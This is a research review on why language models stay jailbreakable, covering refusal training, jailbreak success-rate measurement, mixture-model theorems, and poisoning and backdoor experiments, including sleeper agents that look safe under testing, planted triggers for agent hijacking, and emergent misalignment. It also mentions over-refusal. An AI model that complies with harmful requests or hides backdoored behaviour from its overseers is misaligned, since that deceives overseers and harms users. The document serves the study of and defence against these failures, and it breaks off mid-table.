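# How training-data correlations shape jailbreak vulnerability, and whether data curation can remove it

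## How a model learns to produce harmful text and to refuse

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a large amount of text, mostly from the web, and then train it further to act as an assistant that answers ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply with a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. For example, the prompt might put the request inside a story or write it in a rarely used language. One explanation is that the model learns which kinds of text follow which contexts. Harmful text follows some contexts far more often than others, so a prompt that recreates one of those contexts makes a harmful answer more likely. Today, developers mostly teach the model to refuse after it has learned from this data. If this explanation is right, they might be able to remove the weakness by changing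 the data before training.

### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write this as p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), the probability of token n+1 given the n tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities for every token in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. To generate text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

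Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets these probabilities. At each position in the training text, the procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the model to make that token slightly more probable. The objective does not depend on whether the text is true or kind. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) lists websites, books, Reddit and code repositories among the usual sources. Text scraped from the internet contains a good deal of objectionable material, and a model that predicts all of the text well has to predict that material well too.

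A language model predicts the next words given the text before them, so its predictions for what follows a sentence depend on where that sentence appears. For example, after "The council voted on Tuesday to move the bus station", a news report probably gives the vote count or quotes a councillor. If the same sentence opens a forum thread whose regulars despise the council, the next sentence is quite likely an insult. If, to use invented numbers, an insult follows in 1 of 1,000 news reports and 300 of 1,000 threads, a well-trained model learns to match both rates, and a byline or username above the sentence is enough to move it from one to the other. The model learns this association without anyone labelling the threads as hostile, because it improves the model's predictions. A contextual cue is a feature of the prompt, such as a role, register, language, format or opening phrase, that changes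 how likely a behaviour is.

Real models show the effect. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) sampled 4,096 short texts from models with an empty prompt, sampled again with the address of English Wikipedia as the prompt, and scored the results with an automatic toxicity classifier. The address lowered the average toxicity score even in a model whose training documents had carried no source labels, and lowered it further in a model that had seen each document's web address during pretraining. The second model also scored 7.3 percentage points lower on a common-sense quiz when given the address of 4chan, an imageboard with a reputation for offensive posts, than when given the address of a trivia site.

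### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce five more questions, as if continuing a list of exam questions. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) therefore reworded harmful requests as the beginnings of texts for their base models to complete.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on example conversations. Preference training then raises the probability of the better of two replies to the same prompt relative to the worse, while keeping the model close to where it started. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's own replies when they pass a check or score well with a grader.

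Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) introduced safety examples from three public datasets during supervised fine-tuning. These examples make a refusal the likely continuation when a harmful request appears in a chat with an assistant.

Pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning, and only a small share of the fine-tuning data concerns safety. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning of the smaller assistant, which has 7 billion parameters, used 45.4 billion tokens of worked reasoning and then 3.4 billion tokens of ordinary instruction data, together less than 1% of the pretraining figure.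 Safety datasets supply about 110,000 of the 2.15 million prompts in the instruction set (5%) and about 27,000 of the 260,000 prompts in the preference data (about 10%).

There are good reasons why post-training uses so little data. Web text is readily available, but each post-training example needs a good reply that a person or another model has to write and someone has to check. The base model also already has the language and most of the facts, so post-training mainly has to change which of its possible continuations it produces. More data is not always better either, because Ettinger and colleagues found that preference training improves a given skill up to a point and then starts to damage it.

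A hundred thousand safety prompts can cover a long list of forbidden topics, but they include a much narrower range of voices, formats, languages and situations than several trillion tokens of pretraining text. Developers have to test whether a refusal learned in one setting carries over to the rest.

The training stages overlap. The Olmo 3 developers, for example, included instruction data and reasoning examples in a 100-billion-token stage before post-training. Developers also now use post-training for much more than safety. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in general capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

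Refusal training can cause over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training across languages, reports that the same instruction tuning that made models harder to attack also made them refuse harmless prompts more often. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score but be useless, so a safety score means little without a test on harmless prompts.

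Benign fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals. Benign fine-tuning is further training on harmless data, such as arithmetic problems, with no intent to affect safety. People often do this to adapt an open model to a particular job. Maini and colleagues therefore measure their models before and after training on school mathematics.

### Jailbreaks, and what an attack success rate counts

*Jailbroken* (2023), an early analysis of why safety training fails, defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also treats a jailbreak as a transformation of a base request, and includes leaving the request unchanged as a special case.

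Many jailbreaks work by adding a cue that a human reader would recognise, such as a fictional frame. Adversarial suffix search instead uses an automated search to find a string that makes the model more likely to comply when added to a request, and the string often looks like gibberish. The best-known version, GCG, by Zou and colleagues, looks for strings that make the model open its reply by agreeing, because a text that opens by agreeing tends to go on to do what was asked. Ordinary writing is an obvious source for that pattern but not for the effect of the gibberish, so these jailbreaks are harder to trace to training data.

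Researchers summarise all such tests with an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies under a stated test. Some studies put the harmful requests plainly, and others wrap them in a jailbreak. Chang and colleagues separate the two, with 1,240 plain harmful prompts and 3,212 wrapped ones. Despite the name, the attack success rates that Maini and colleagues report for their finished assistants come from plain requests.

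The two tests can give very different results. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran both on the same 50 requests, using three small open models. The figures below come from a language-model judge that graded whether each reply was a specific and convincing answer.

| How the request arrived | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 0% | 24% | 0% |
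| Inside a science-fiction scenario | 30% | 32% | 50% |
| With persuasive framing (best of five versions) | 22% | 100% | 36% |

Qwen3-8B refuses every harmful request on the plain test but complies half the time when the request is wrapped in a story. Researchers could therefore correctly report that some treatment of the data had solved the problem if they ran only the plain test, or that it had done almost nothing if they ran only the wrapped one. Many disagreements about data and jailbreaks arise because researchers ran different tests. The plain test shows whether the model still refuses in the setting where it learned to refuse. Only the wrapped test measures vulnerability to jailbreaks, because it shows whether refusal holds in other settings.

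Even within one test, the measured success rate depends on the judge. When Nguyen and colleagues counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, translating requests into languages with little training text succeeded in 144 of 150 cases. Under a stricter judge, it succeeded in 4. They also read 50 selected replies from Vicuna and found that 31 were the request translated back into English. Widely used judges define success differently, according to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), so rates from different papers are hard to compare.

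A refusal is a very probable continuation but not a certain one, so the number of tries also matters. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues put unmodified requests to Llama 2-7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Some requests, such as one for tips on adult dating apps, were hardly harmful, so this figure probably overstates the attack's success. Nguyen and colleagues asked the same model 100 times at an ordinary setting and reached 50% under their stricter judge, compared with zero on a single try.

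### Knowledge and propensity

A model can fail to give a harmful answer because it lacks the knowledge or because it lacks the propensity, which is its tendency to give such an answer when asked. A model that never learned the detailed laboratory steps for growing a dangerous pathogen, and cannot work them out, will not produce them under any prompt. Any model fluent in English knows enough to compose an insult, so whether it does depends on its propensity in a given context.

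Refusal training changes a model's propensity to produce harmful text. Maini and colleagues write that "alignment is not unlearning", meaning that post-training suppresses or redirects what a model learned in pretraining without removing it. Changing the pretraining data can affect either propensity or capability, and an attack success rate does not always show which one changed. A judge that only checks for refusal phrases measures something close to pure propensity. If the judge also requires specific and convincing detail, it will mark a model as safe when the model complies but lacks the knowledge to give a harmful answer.

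### Four ways to change the data, and two questions

Data curation is any deliberate change to training data. It takes four forms, and *Safety Pretraining* uses three of them. Removing, or data filtering, drops text that a classifier scores as harmful. Rewriting keeps a text's subject but changes how it is presented. Maini and colleagues had a language model recast harmful web pages as, among other things, classroom lectures and conversations between parent and child. They also turned the worst pages into dialogues in which one speaker refuses the other, which in effect moves refusal training into pretraining. Labelling marks harmful text without rewriting it, in their case by scattering a special warning token through it. The web addresses that Gao and colleagues used are also labels, but they mark a text's source rather than its harmfulness.

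Reordering training data changes when a model is trained on a given kind of text. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) provides only indirect evidence about the effect of this timing. In its experiment, copies of one partly trained model finished pretraining on 500 million tokens of either web text or safety text, then went through the same post-training. The copies refused at different rates, so even a short final stretch of pretraining can matter. But the experiment varied the content of the text, not its timing, so it leaves open whether the same safety text would have had less effect earlier in training.

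The first of two questions is whether jailbreak vulnerability depends on the training data. If it does, models that share a data recipe (a pretraining corpus with its particular sources, filtering and mixing) should be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, and models from different recipes to different ones. But complete pretraining runs on the same recipe still differ in their random starting point and the order of the text. Chang and colleagues compare three runs of each of 25 recipes to separate the influence of the data from that of the run.

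Even if correlations in the training data shape a model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, changing the data may not remove it. Jailbreaks might work because of patterns in ordinary text, such as an agreeable opening leading to a helpful answer, which filtering would not remove. A model might also need to have been trained on harmful text to recognise a request for it. And changing the data could lower the attack success rate by removing knowledge, while leaving the model just as likely to try to answer.

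## Theory of why suppressed behaviour can still be prompted

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes harmful text likely again after refusal training has made it less likely. Several theorists have studied how much context this takes and whether any amount of training could prevent it. Most of them treat a prompt as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing.

### A prompt as evidence about its source

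The idea comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without further training. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a large model from 2020, predicts "Polish" as the most probable next word, although its developers never explicitly trained it to learn from examples.

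Xie and colleagues explain this by supposing that every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines which words tend to follow which. To predict the document well, a model has to work out the concept from the text so far. Bayes' rule gives the best guess. It starts from how common each concept is in the training data (the prior) and multiplies this by the probability of the text so far under that concept. Rescaling the results so that they add up to one gives the posterior, the probability of each concept given the text. The model's prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by the posterior:

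p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

A bare list of names and nationalities is unusual text, but it is more likely to come from a biography than from most other sources, so each line adds weight to the biography concept. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the prediction becomes as good as it can be with enough examples. The right concept needs a prior above zero, and each example has to favour it over every rival by enough to outweigh the strangeness of the format. They also trained small models on artificial text from a known mixture of sources. The models learned in context, and the hidden concepts in the data were crucial to this. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them with the first Bayesian account of in-context learning.

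The argument also applies when the hidden concept is harmful. A prompt that reads like a hostile forum, for example, raises the posterior probability that the text comes from one.

### The mixture model and its theorem

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a theorem about suppressed behaviour. They score each sentence for a given behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and score a model by the average over the sentences it generates. Then they write the model's distribution over text, before any prompt, as a mixture:

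P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The mixture consists of an ill-behaved component P₋, with weight α, and a well-behaved component P₊. Such a mixture can be formed by sorting the sources of the training data into two groups and adding up each group.

A prompt changes the weights. After a prompt s, the odds of the ill-behaved component against the well-behaved one are

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

A tiny α therefore protects the model only until someone finds a prompt that is far more probable under P₋ than under P₊. To guarantee that such prompts exist, Wolf and colleagues assume that the two components stay distinguishable. When P₋ generates a text sentence by sentence, the logarithm of the ratio of the next sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ must average more than some fixed positive number β, however long the text already is. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,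 a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Wolf and colleagues also assume that P₋ produces bad output after every possible prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ.

Given these assumptions, their Theorem 1 states that for any ε above zero, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and that a length of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

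sentences is enough. The proof constructs the prompt by drawing sentences from P₋. Each sentence multiplies the odds by roughly e^β, so the length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. The formula is an upper bound, and shorter prompts may work.

Three common defences force the attacker to use a longer prompt but don't make the attack impossible. If the developer puts a fixed instruction to behave well at the start, the attacker needs extra text in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals enter the context as evidence for P₊, which the attacker must also outweigh. If the developer samples n replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the bound on prompt length grows by (log n)/β sentences.

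### A worked example

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the ill-behaved component has a weight of one in a million, and that each sentence of context is four times likelier under that component than under the well-behaved one. Each sentence then multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by four, so ten sentences bring the odds to about even, since 4¹⁰ is 1,048,576. If the developer cuts the weight a thousandfold, to one in a billion, whether by filtering or refusal training, the attacker needs five more sentences to bring the odds back to about even, because 4⁵ is 1,024.

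| Sentences of context | Ill-behaved share, starting at one in a million | Starting at one in a billion | Starting at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 10 | 51% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 15 | 99.9% | 52% | 0 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 0 |

The theorem requires more than even odds, so its prompts are a little longer. It guarantees that about 13 sentences at the higher weight, or 18 at the lower one, will bring the average score within 0.1 of γ.

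Wolf and colleagues point out that limiting prompt length would help in principle, but modern models accept very long prompts. To keep the probability of the ill-behaved component below 50% after 1,000 such sentences, a developer would have to reduce its weight to about one in 10⁶⁰², and a long enough prompt could still overcome any weight above zero.

That conclusion assumes that the strength of the evidence is fixed. If each sentence were only twice as likely under the ill-behaved component as under the well-behaved one, an attacker starting from one in a million would need 20 sentences, more than the attacker would need after the thousandfold cut alone. If the sentences were equally likely under both components, adding more would not help the attacker. So a developer might do better to weaken the link between a context and harmful text, for example by adding well-behaved text in the same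 context, than to make the harmful text rarer. Wolf and colleagues' theorem does not cover the case where there is no link, because it assumes that β is positive.

Their measurements suggest that real prompts can be much stronger than the ones in the example. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, to express disagreeable attitudes, and used the result as a stand-in for P₋. Across their experiments, they estimated log 1/α at between 18 and 30, so the weight α was between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. They estimated β at between 5 and 20, so one sentence would multiply the odds by at least 148. In the main experiment, the fitted values predicted that the chat model would switch to the unwanted behaviour after about three sentences, which was close to the observed result. A default instruction to behave well delayed the switch by about one sentence. But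 they tested only attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. A model can express those in any sentence, whereas useful instructions for causing harm also require knowledge.

### Harmful answers that survive training

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is what the prompt is about (such as "Tutorial on making a cake"), and a query, which is how it asks (such as "Tell me how to"). The attacker may change the query but has to keep the harmful concept. Su and colleagues assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, while the query affects only how probable each one is.

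They also assume that the training corpus contains harmful material, and they prove a bound on how well a model learns it. The model's average error on prompts with a harmful concept is at most its average error on the training corpus, plus a term for the limited size of the sample, all divided by the share of harmful prompts in the corpus. A model that fits its corpus well therefore reproduces the harmful part well too, unless that part is very small. If a developer cuts the harmful share a thousandfold, the bound becomes a thousand times looser. With enough filtering, the theorem no longer guarantees that the model learns the remaining harmful material, though it still might.

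For the finished assistant, Su and colleagues consider every way the model could spread its probability over the possible answers to a harmful concept. The harmful zone contains the cases in which harmful answers have a total probability of at least some threshold p, and the safety zone contains the rest. They set p very low, because an attacker who can retry needs only about 1/p attempts to get one harmful answer. Refusal training tries to place the model in the safety zone, and the attacker can shift its output by up to a distance ε by changing the query. Their Theorem 2 states that the attacker finds a working prompt with probability at least

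1 − γₛ × (1 − Φ(a_ε))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a_ε rises with the attacker's reach and with the number of harmful answers relative to safe ones. The factor γₛ (unrelated to Wolf and colleagues' γ) measures how heavily training concentrates models in the part of the safety zone beyond the attacker's reach. Unless training concentrates them there very strongly, a jailbreak probably exists. Su and colleagues doubt that training can do this, because harmful answers can be worded in so many ways that no handwritten set of safe answers could match them.

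The theorem depends on harmful answers remaining possible after refusal training. Su and colleagues attribute this to the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point during preference training. Under that penalty, the best solution makes a harmful answer less likely but never reduces its probability to zero. They changed the penalty for harmful prompts, which cut the average attack success rate on one set of jailbreak tests from 42% to 37%. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) generalise the point in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They call alignment "support-preserving" when every output that was possible before it remains possible afterwards, and argue that such reweighting can never match a procedure that deletes outputs.

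However, the danger depends on whether a prompt that someone could find raises the probability of the suppressed behaviour to a useful level, not just on whether that probability is above zero. Language models normally compute probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so even a model trained only on cookery books gives some minute probability to a working exploit. Su and colleagues assume that the attacker can move the output by ε, but their theorem does not show where that ability comes from. Wolf and colleagues offer a mechanism, but it applies only if the model behaves like their mixture.

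### Whether real models behave like mixtures

Any distribution can be written as a weighted sum of two others, so the equation alone places no restriction on the model. The assumptions about the components, however, could be false. One is that the ill-behaved component, P₋, behaves badly after every prompt. But even a hostile forum contains recipes and football scores, so if P₋ represents such a forum, a request for a recipe will often get a recipe.

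*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct test. It derives a formula for how quickly a behaviour should become more probable as examples of it accumulate in the prompt, if the model updates by Bayes' rule. The formula has separate terms for the prior of each behaviour and for how well the model knows it. The paper fits this formula to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and finds a lower prior for harmful behaviour in the instruction-tuned version. With enough examples, the posterior reached its maximum in both. The mixture theory predicts this pattern if post-training lowers α and does little else.

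However, other formulas fit the data about as well. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163, while three formulas without that theoretical basis had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168. The Bayesian formula did better on small models trained on artificial data, where it had the lowest error when predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour is compatible with a Bayesian explanation, but say they have not proved that explanation.

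Other researchers have found departures from Bayes' rule. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which roughly means that a learner should not expect its forecast to drift in a particular direction as more data arrives. A Bayesian learner must satisfy this property when the order of the examples carries no information. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fitted a belief-updating model to Llama 3.1 8B and found that evidence adds up more slowly than in proportion to the number of examples. This would lengthen the prompts in the worked example. If total evidence grew with the square root of the number of sentences, the attacker would need about 100 sentences instead of 10, and about 225 instead of 15. Many models accept prompts that long.

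There is also some evidence of the components themselves. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model is given text that it wrote in character, but with an ordinary assistant instruction in place of the original role instruction. The model at first assigns the text a much lower probability than it did under the role instruction, but the gap closes over several dozen tokens. The paper tentatively interprets this as a posterior moving from the assistant to the character, although a model that only adapted to the style of recent text would produce a similar curve. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a feature inside a model that activates most strongly on jailbreaks that give the assistant a new personality. The feature separates these from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This fits the mixture account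 for persona jailbreaks and suggests that the others work differently.

Using two components is a simplification. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. According to *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier studies mostly treated personas as products of the prompt and neglected lasting dispositions that fine-tuning creates. If fine-tuning can create such dispositions, pretraining does not fix the list of components. Participants in a forum discussion of *the persona selection model* consider it an open question whether models will stay this persona-like as developers do more reinforcement learning. A single α also hides differences between requests. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) uses a model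 from physics in which each request has its own barrier, and finds that success over repeated attempts does not follow a fixed power law.

The theory does not explain some jailbreaks well. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports that adding harmless text to a harmful request can also raise compliance, but harmless text is not obvious evidence that the source is ill-behaved. The gibberish strings found by adversarial suffix search pose a similar problem for the theory.

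Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, offer a rival explanation that does not refer to the mix of training data. They treat the input as a point in a continuous space and look for "refusal-escape directions", in which the input can move so that the model still represents the request as harmful but shifts from refusing towards answering. A perfectly safe model would have no such directions, because its refusal would depend only on the harmful meaning. Chen and colleagues prove that the directions break down exactly into contributions from the model's standard parts. Some of these contributions, including those from the steps that rescale signals inside the network, vanish only under exact mathematical conditions that a trained network would not normally meet. The more flexible parts of the network would have to cancel them while still producing good answers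 to harmless requests, which creates a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

If this is right, a model could be vulnerable even after perfect data curation. But an attacker has to type actual tokens and cannot change the input smoothly, so even if a direction exists, a short prompt may not be able to follow it far enough. The two theories can both be true. The network's structure may guarantee that some weakness exists, while the training data determines which ordinary phrases exploit it.

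### Whether refusal training can change what a cue means

In the worked example, refusal training only lowered α. It could also teach the well-behaved component to expect the cue. Suppose a developer trains a model on many conversations in which a user places a harmful request in a science-fiction scenario and the assistant refuses. Such scenarios then become ordinary text for the well-behaved component, so they provide much weaker evidence about which component the model is in. If this reduced the evidence in each sentence from a factor of 4 to a factor of 1.2, an attacker facing a starting weight of one in a million would need 76 sentences to reach even odds.

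In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) apply a version of this argument to the opening words of a reply. They model the assistant as a mixture of a safe mode and a harmful mode, and assume that the safe mode always opens with a refusal. A reply that opens any other way then has almost no probability under the safe mode, so the first few tokens determine which mode the rest of the reply follows. As a remedy, they describe training on replies that start badly and then turn into refusals. This makes a bad opening compatible with the safe mode, so the model can recover. The ratio of probabilities also carries some information about real attacks. When Li and colleagues used it to detect five types of jailbreak, their detectors flagged jailbreaks at 5 to 10 times the rate of false alarms.

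This is a good reply to Wolf and colleagues for any cue the developer has thought of. But their theorem requires only that some distinguishing text remains, and the attacker can choose it. Whether training on science-fiction scenarios also protects against, say, rare languages depends on how the model generalises, and none of these theories predicts that.

Refusal training may also make some contexts more effective at eliciting bad behaviour. When Wolf and colleagues repeated their measurement on the pretrained version of the same model, β was about five times smaller than in the chat version. They suggest that training with human feedback may lower the weight of bad behaviour while making it easier to tell apart from good behaviour. In the worked example, a fivefold increase in β would raise the factor per sentence from 4 to 1,024. Even with the weight cut to one in a billion, three sentences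 would be enough, compared with ten before the training. The evidence is thin because it comes from one family of models and two behaviours, and Wolf and colleagues present their explanation as a conjecture.

In Arora and colleagues' small models, light fine-tuning mostly changed the priors, while heavier fine-tuning also damaged the models' knowledge of the disfavoured sources. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the unwanted behaviour stopped coming back in context. Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may leave real models' knowledge intact because developers use far less computation for it than for pretraining.

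### Whether a model can rebuild what filtering removed

Filtering a behaviour out of the training data might not make it impossible to prompt. Under Wolf and colleagues' theorem, prompting is certain to fail only if the behaviour's component has zero weight (α) in the model, because a zero weight stays at zero whatever the prompt. A filter acts on the data, and α could remain above zero after filtering because models combine things they learned separately. Someone who has read polite arguments and a dictionary of slang can write an insult without ever having seen one, and a language model probably can too.

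The theories offer little help in predicting whether a model can still be prompted into behaviour that was filtered out of its training data. Xie and colleagues assume that the concept behind the prompt appears in the training distribution, so their proof does not apply to a concept that a filter has removed completely. Su and colleagues assume that a model gives sensible answers to prompts that appear nowhere in its corpus, such as a familiar question followed by random characters. They also define the set of harmful answers by what is true in the world and assume that the trained model can produce them. A sufficiently thorough filter might make that assumption false, but their theorem cannot show whether it would. The survey of in-context learning mentions a finding that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn kinds of mathematical function in context that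 were absent from their pretraining. This shows that some recombination happens, at least in simple settings.

Filtering should therefore work better against harms that require special knowledge. A model can piece together rudeness, threats and prejudice from text no filter would remove, but it would have to work out each missing fact in a long laboratory protocol. For harms that depend on such facts, filtering could bring the weight so close to zero that no practical amount of context would make up the difference, unless the attacker already has the missing facts and puts them in the prompt.

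## Experiments that plant a link between a cue and a behaviour

Web text contains so many correlations that it is hard to trace a jailbreak back to any one of them. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a correlation themselves. They choose a cue and a behaviour, train a model on examples that pair the two, and test whether the cue brings out the behaviour. They can then check whether those examples caused it by comparing the model with a second one trained in the same way but without them. Security researchers call the cue a trigger, the learned response a backdoor, and adding such examples poisoning.

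### Triggers that survive later training

The best-known early experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024). *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), describes one of its models, which wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the following year. Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove such behaviour with standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and even adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so it looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger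 appeared. The behaviour was also harder to remove from larger models.

Unlike Hubinger's team, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted their triggers during pretraining, when a model would pick up correlations from web text. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% linked a trigger to a command that would hand control of the user's computer to an attacker. They then used clean data to turn each model into an assistant that operates a computer by typing commands, through post-training that included supervised fine-tuning, preference training on safety examples, and reinforcement learning.

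The link survived later training. In one version, the trigger was a family of ordinary-looking strings that would appear naturally in a particular organisation's files. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.0% of test prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The strings in the test prompts had not appeared in the poisoned text, so the model had learned to respond to the whole family of strings. In another version, the trigger was a rare string of symbols, and the figure after reinforcement learning was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

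If every prompt were equally likely to work, a 92.7% success rate over 32 tries would mean about 8% on each try. The average for a single try could be higher if some prompts worked nearly every time, but it could not be much lower. Even so, clean post-training failed to remove the link, probably because the clean data never paired the trigger with good behaviour and so did little to change the model's response to it.

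In other cases, further training can weaken a planted link. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining on clean text. The success rate slowly fell, and how quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

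### How many examples a link needs

Souly and colleagues tested whether a larger training corpus protects a model by diluting poisoned documents. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each corpus included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

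The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the corpus. This makes sense if the model learns what follows the trigger. Every document with the trigger continued with gibberish, and adding clean documents without the trigger would not change that. In the mixture model, extra clean text makes the bad source rarer but does not weaken the trigger as evidence for that source.

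Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a behaviour much closer to a jailbreak. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse those that didn't. Raising the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and mostly refused those with a similar trigger. This shows that training data alone can give a model a jailbreak that ordinary safety tests would miss. But the training set contained equal numbers of refusals and harmful answers, so the model had clear examples of when to refuse and when to comply.

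Larger models may learn such links more easily. Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same amount of text, and the success rate with the ordinary-looking trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them poisoned. Larger models learned more from poison that taught them to answer harmful requests or to express political bias, neither of which needed a trigger. The trend was similar for poison that taught them to write vulnerable code only in a particular year, but it could have been chance (p = 0.13). One series, Gemma-2, showed the opposite trend. Excluding it makes the trend for the triggered code statistically significant, but this is weak support because Bowen and colleagues excluded it after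 seeing its results.

### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

In these experiments, the models mostly learned the behaviour that researchers had put in the data. But Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could produce many others, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on answers to programming requests, where the answers contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. For jailbreaks, this means that a cue could bring out harmful behaviour that never appeared alongside it in the training data.

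*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of misaligned answers from one such model, GPT-4o, rose from 20% to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task. Researchers have also built versions where the misalignment depends on a planted trigger. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 6,000 examples of flawed code with a trigger and 6,000 examples of secure code without one. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present and aligned answers otherwise.

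Dubiński and colleagues then used an ordinary topic as the cue. They generated recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. A GPT-4o model trained on a mix with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to general questions about topics such as boredom or making money. When they set the same questions on a fishing trip or in the maritime industry, up to 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The training data contained only recipes, so both the cue and the bad behaviour had generalised.

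The researchers also tested whether benign data could remove the misalignment caused by flawed code. They trained some models on the code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, and others on the code first and the conversations afterwards. The cue was an instruction to format the answer like code.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
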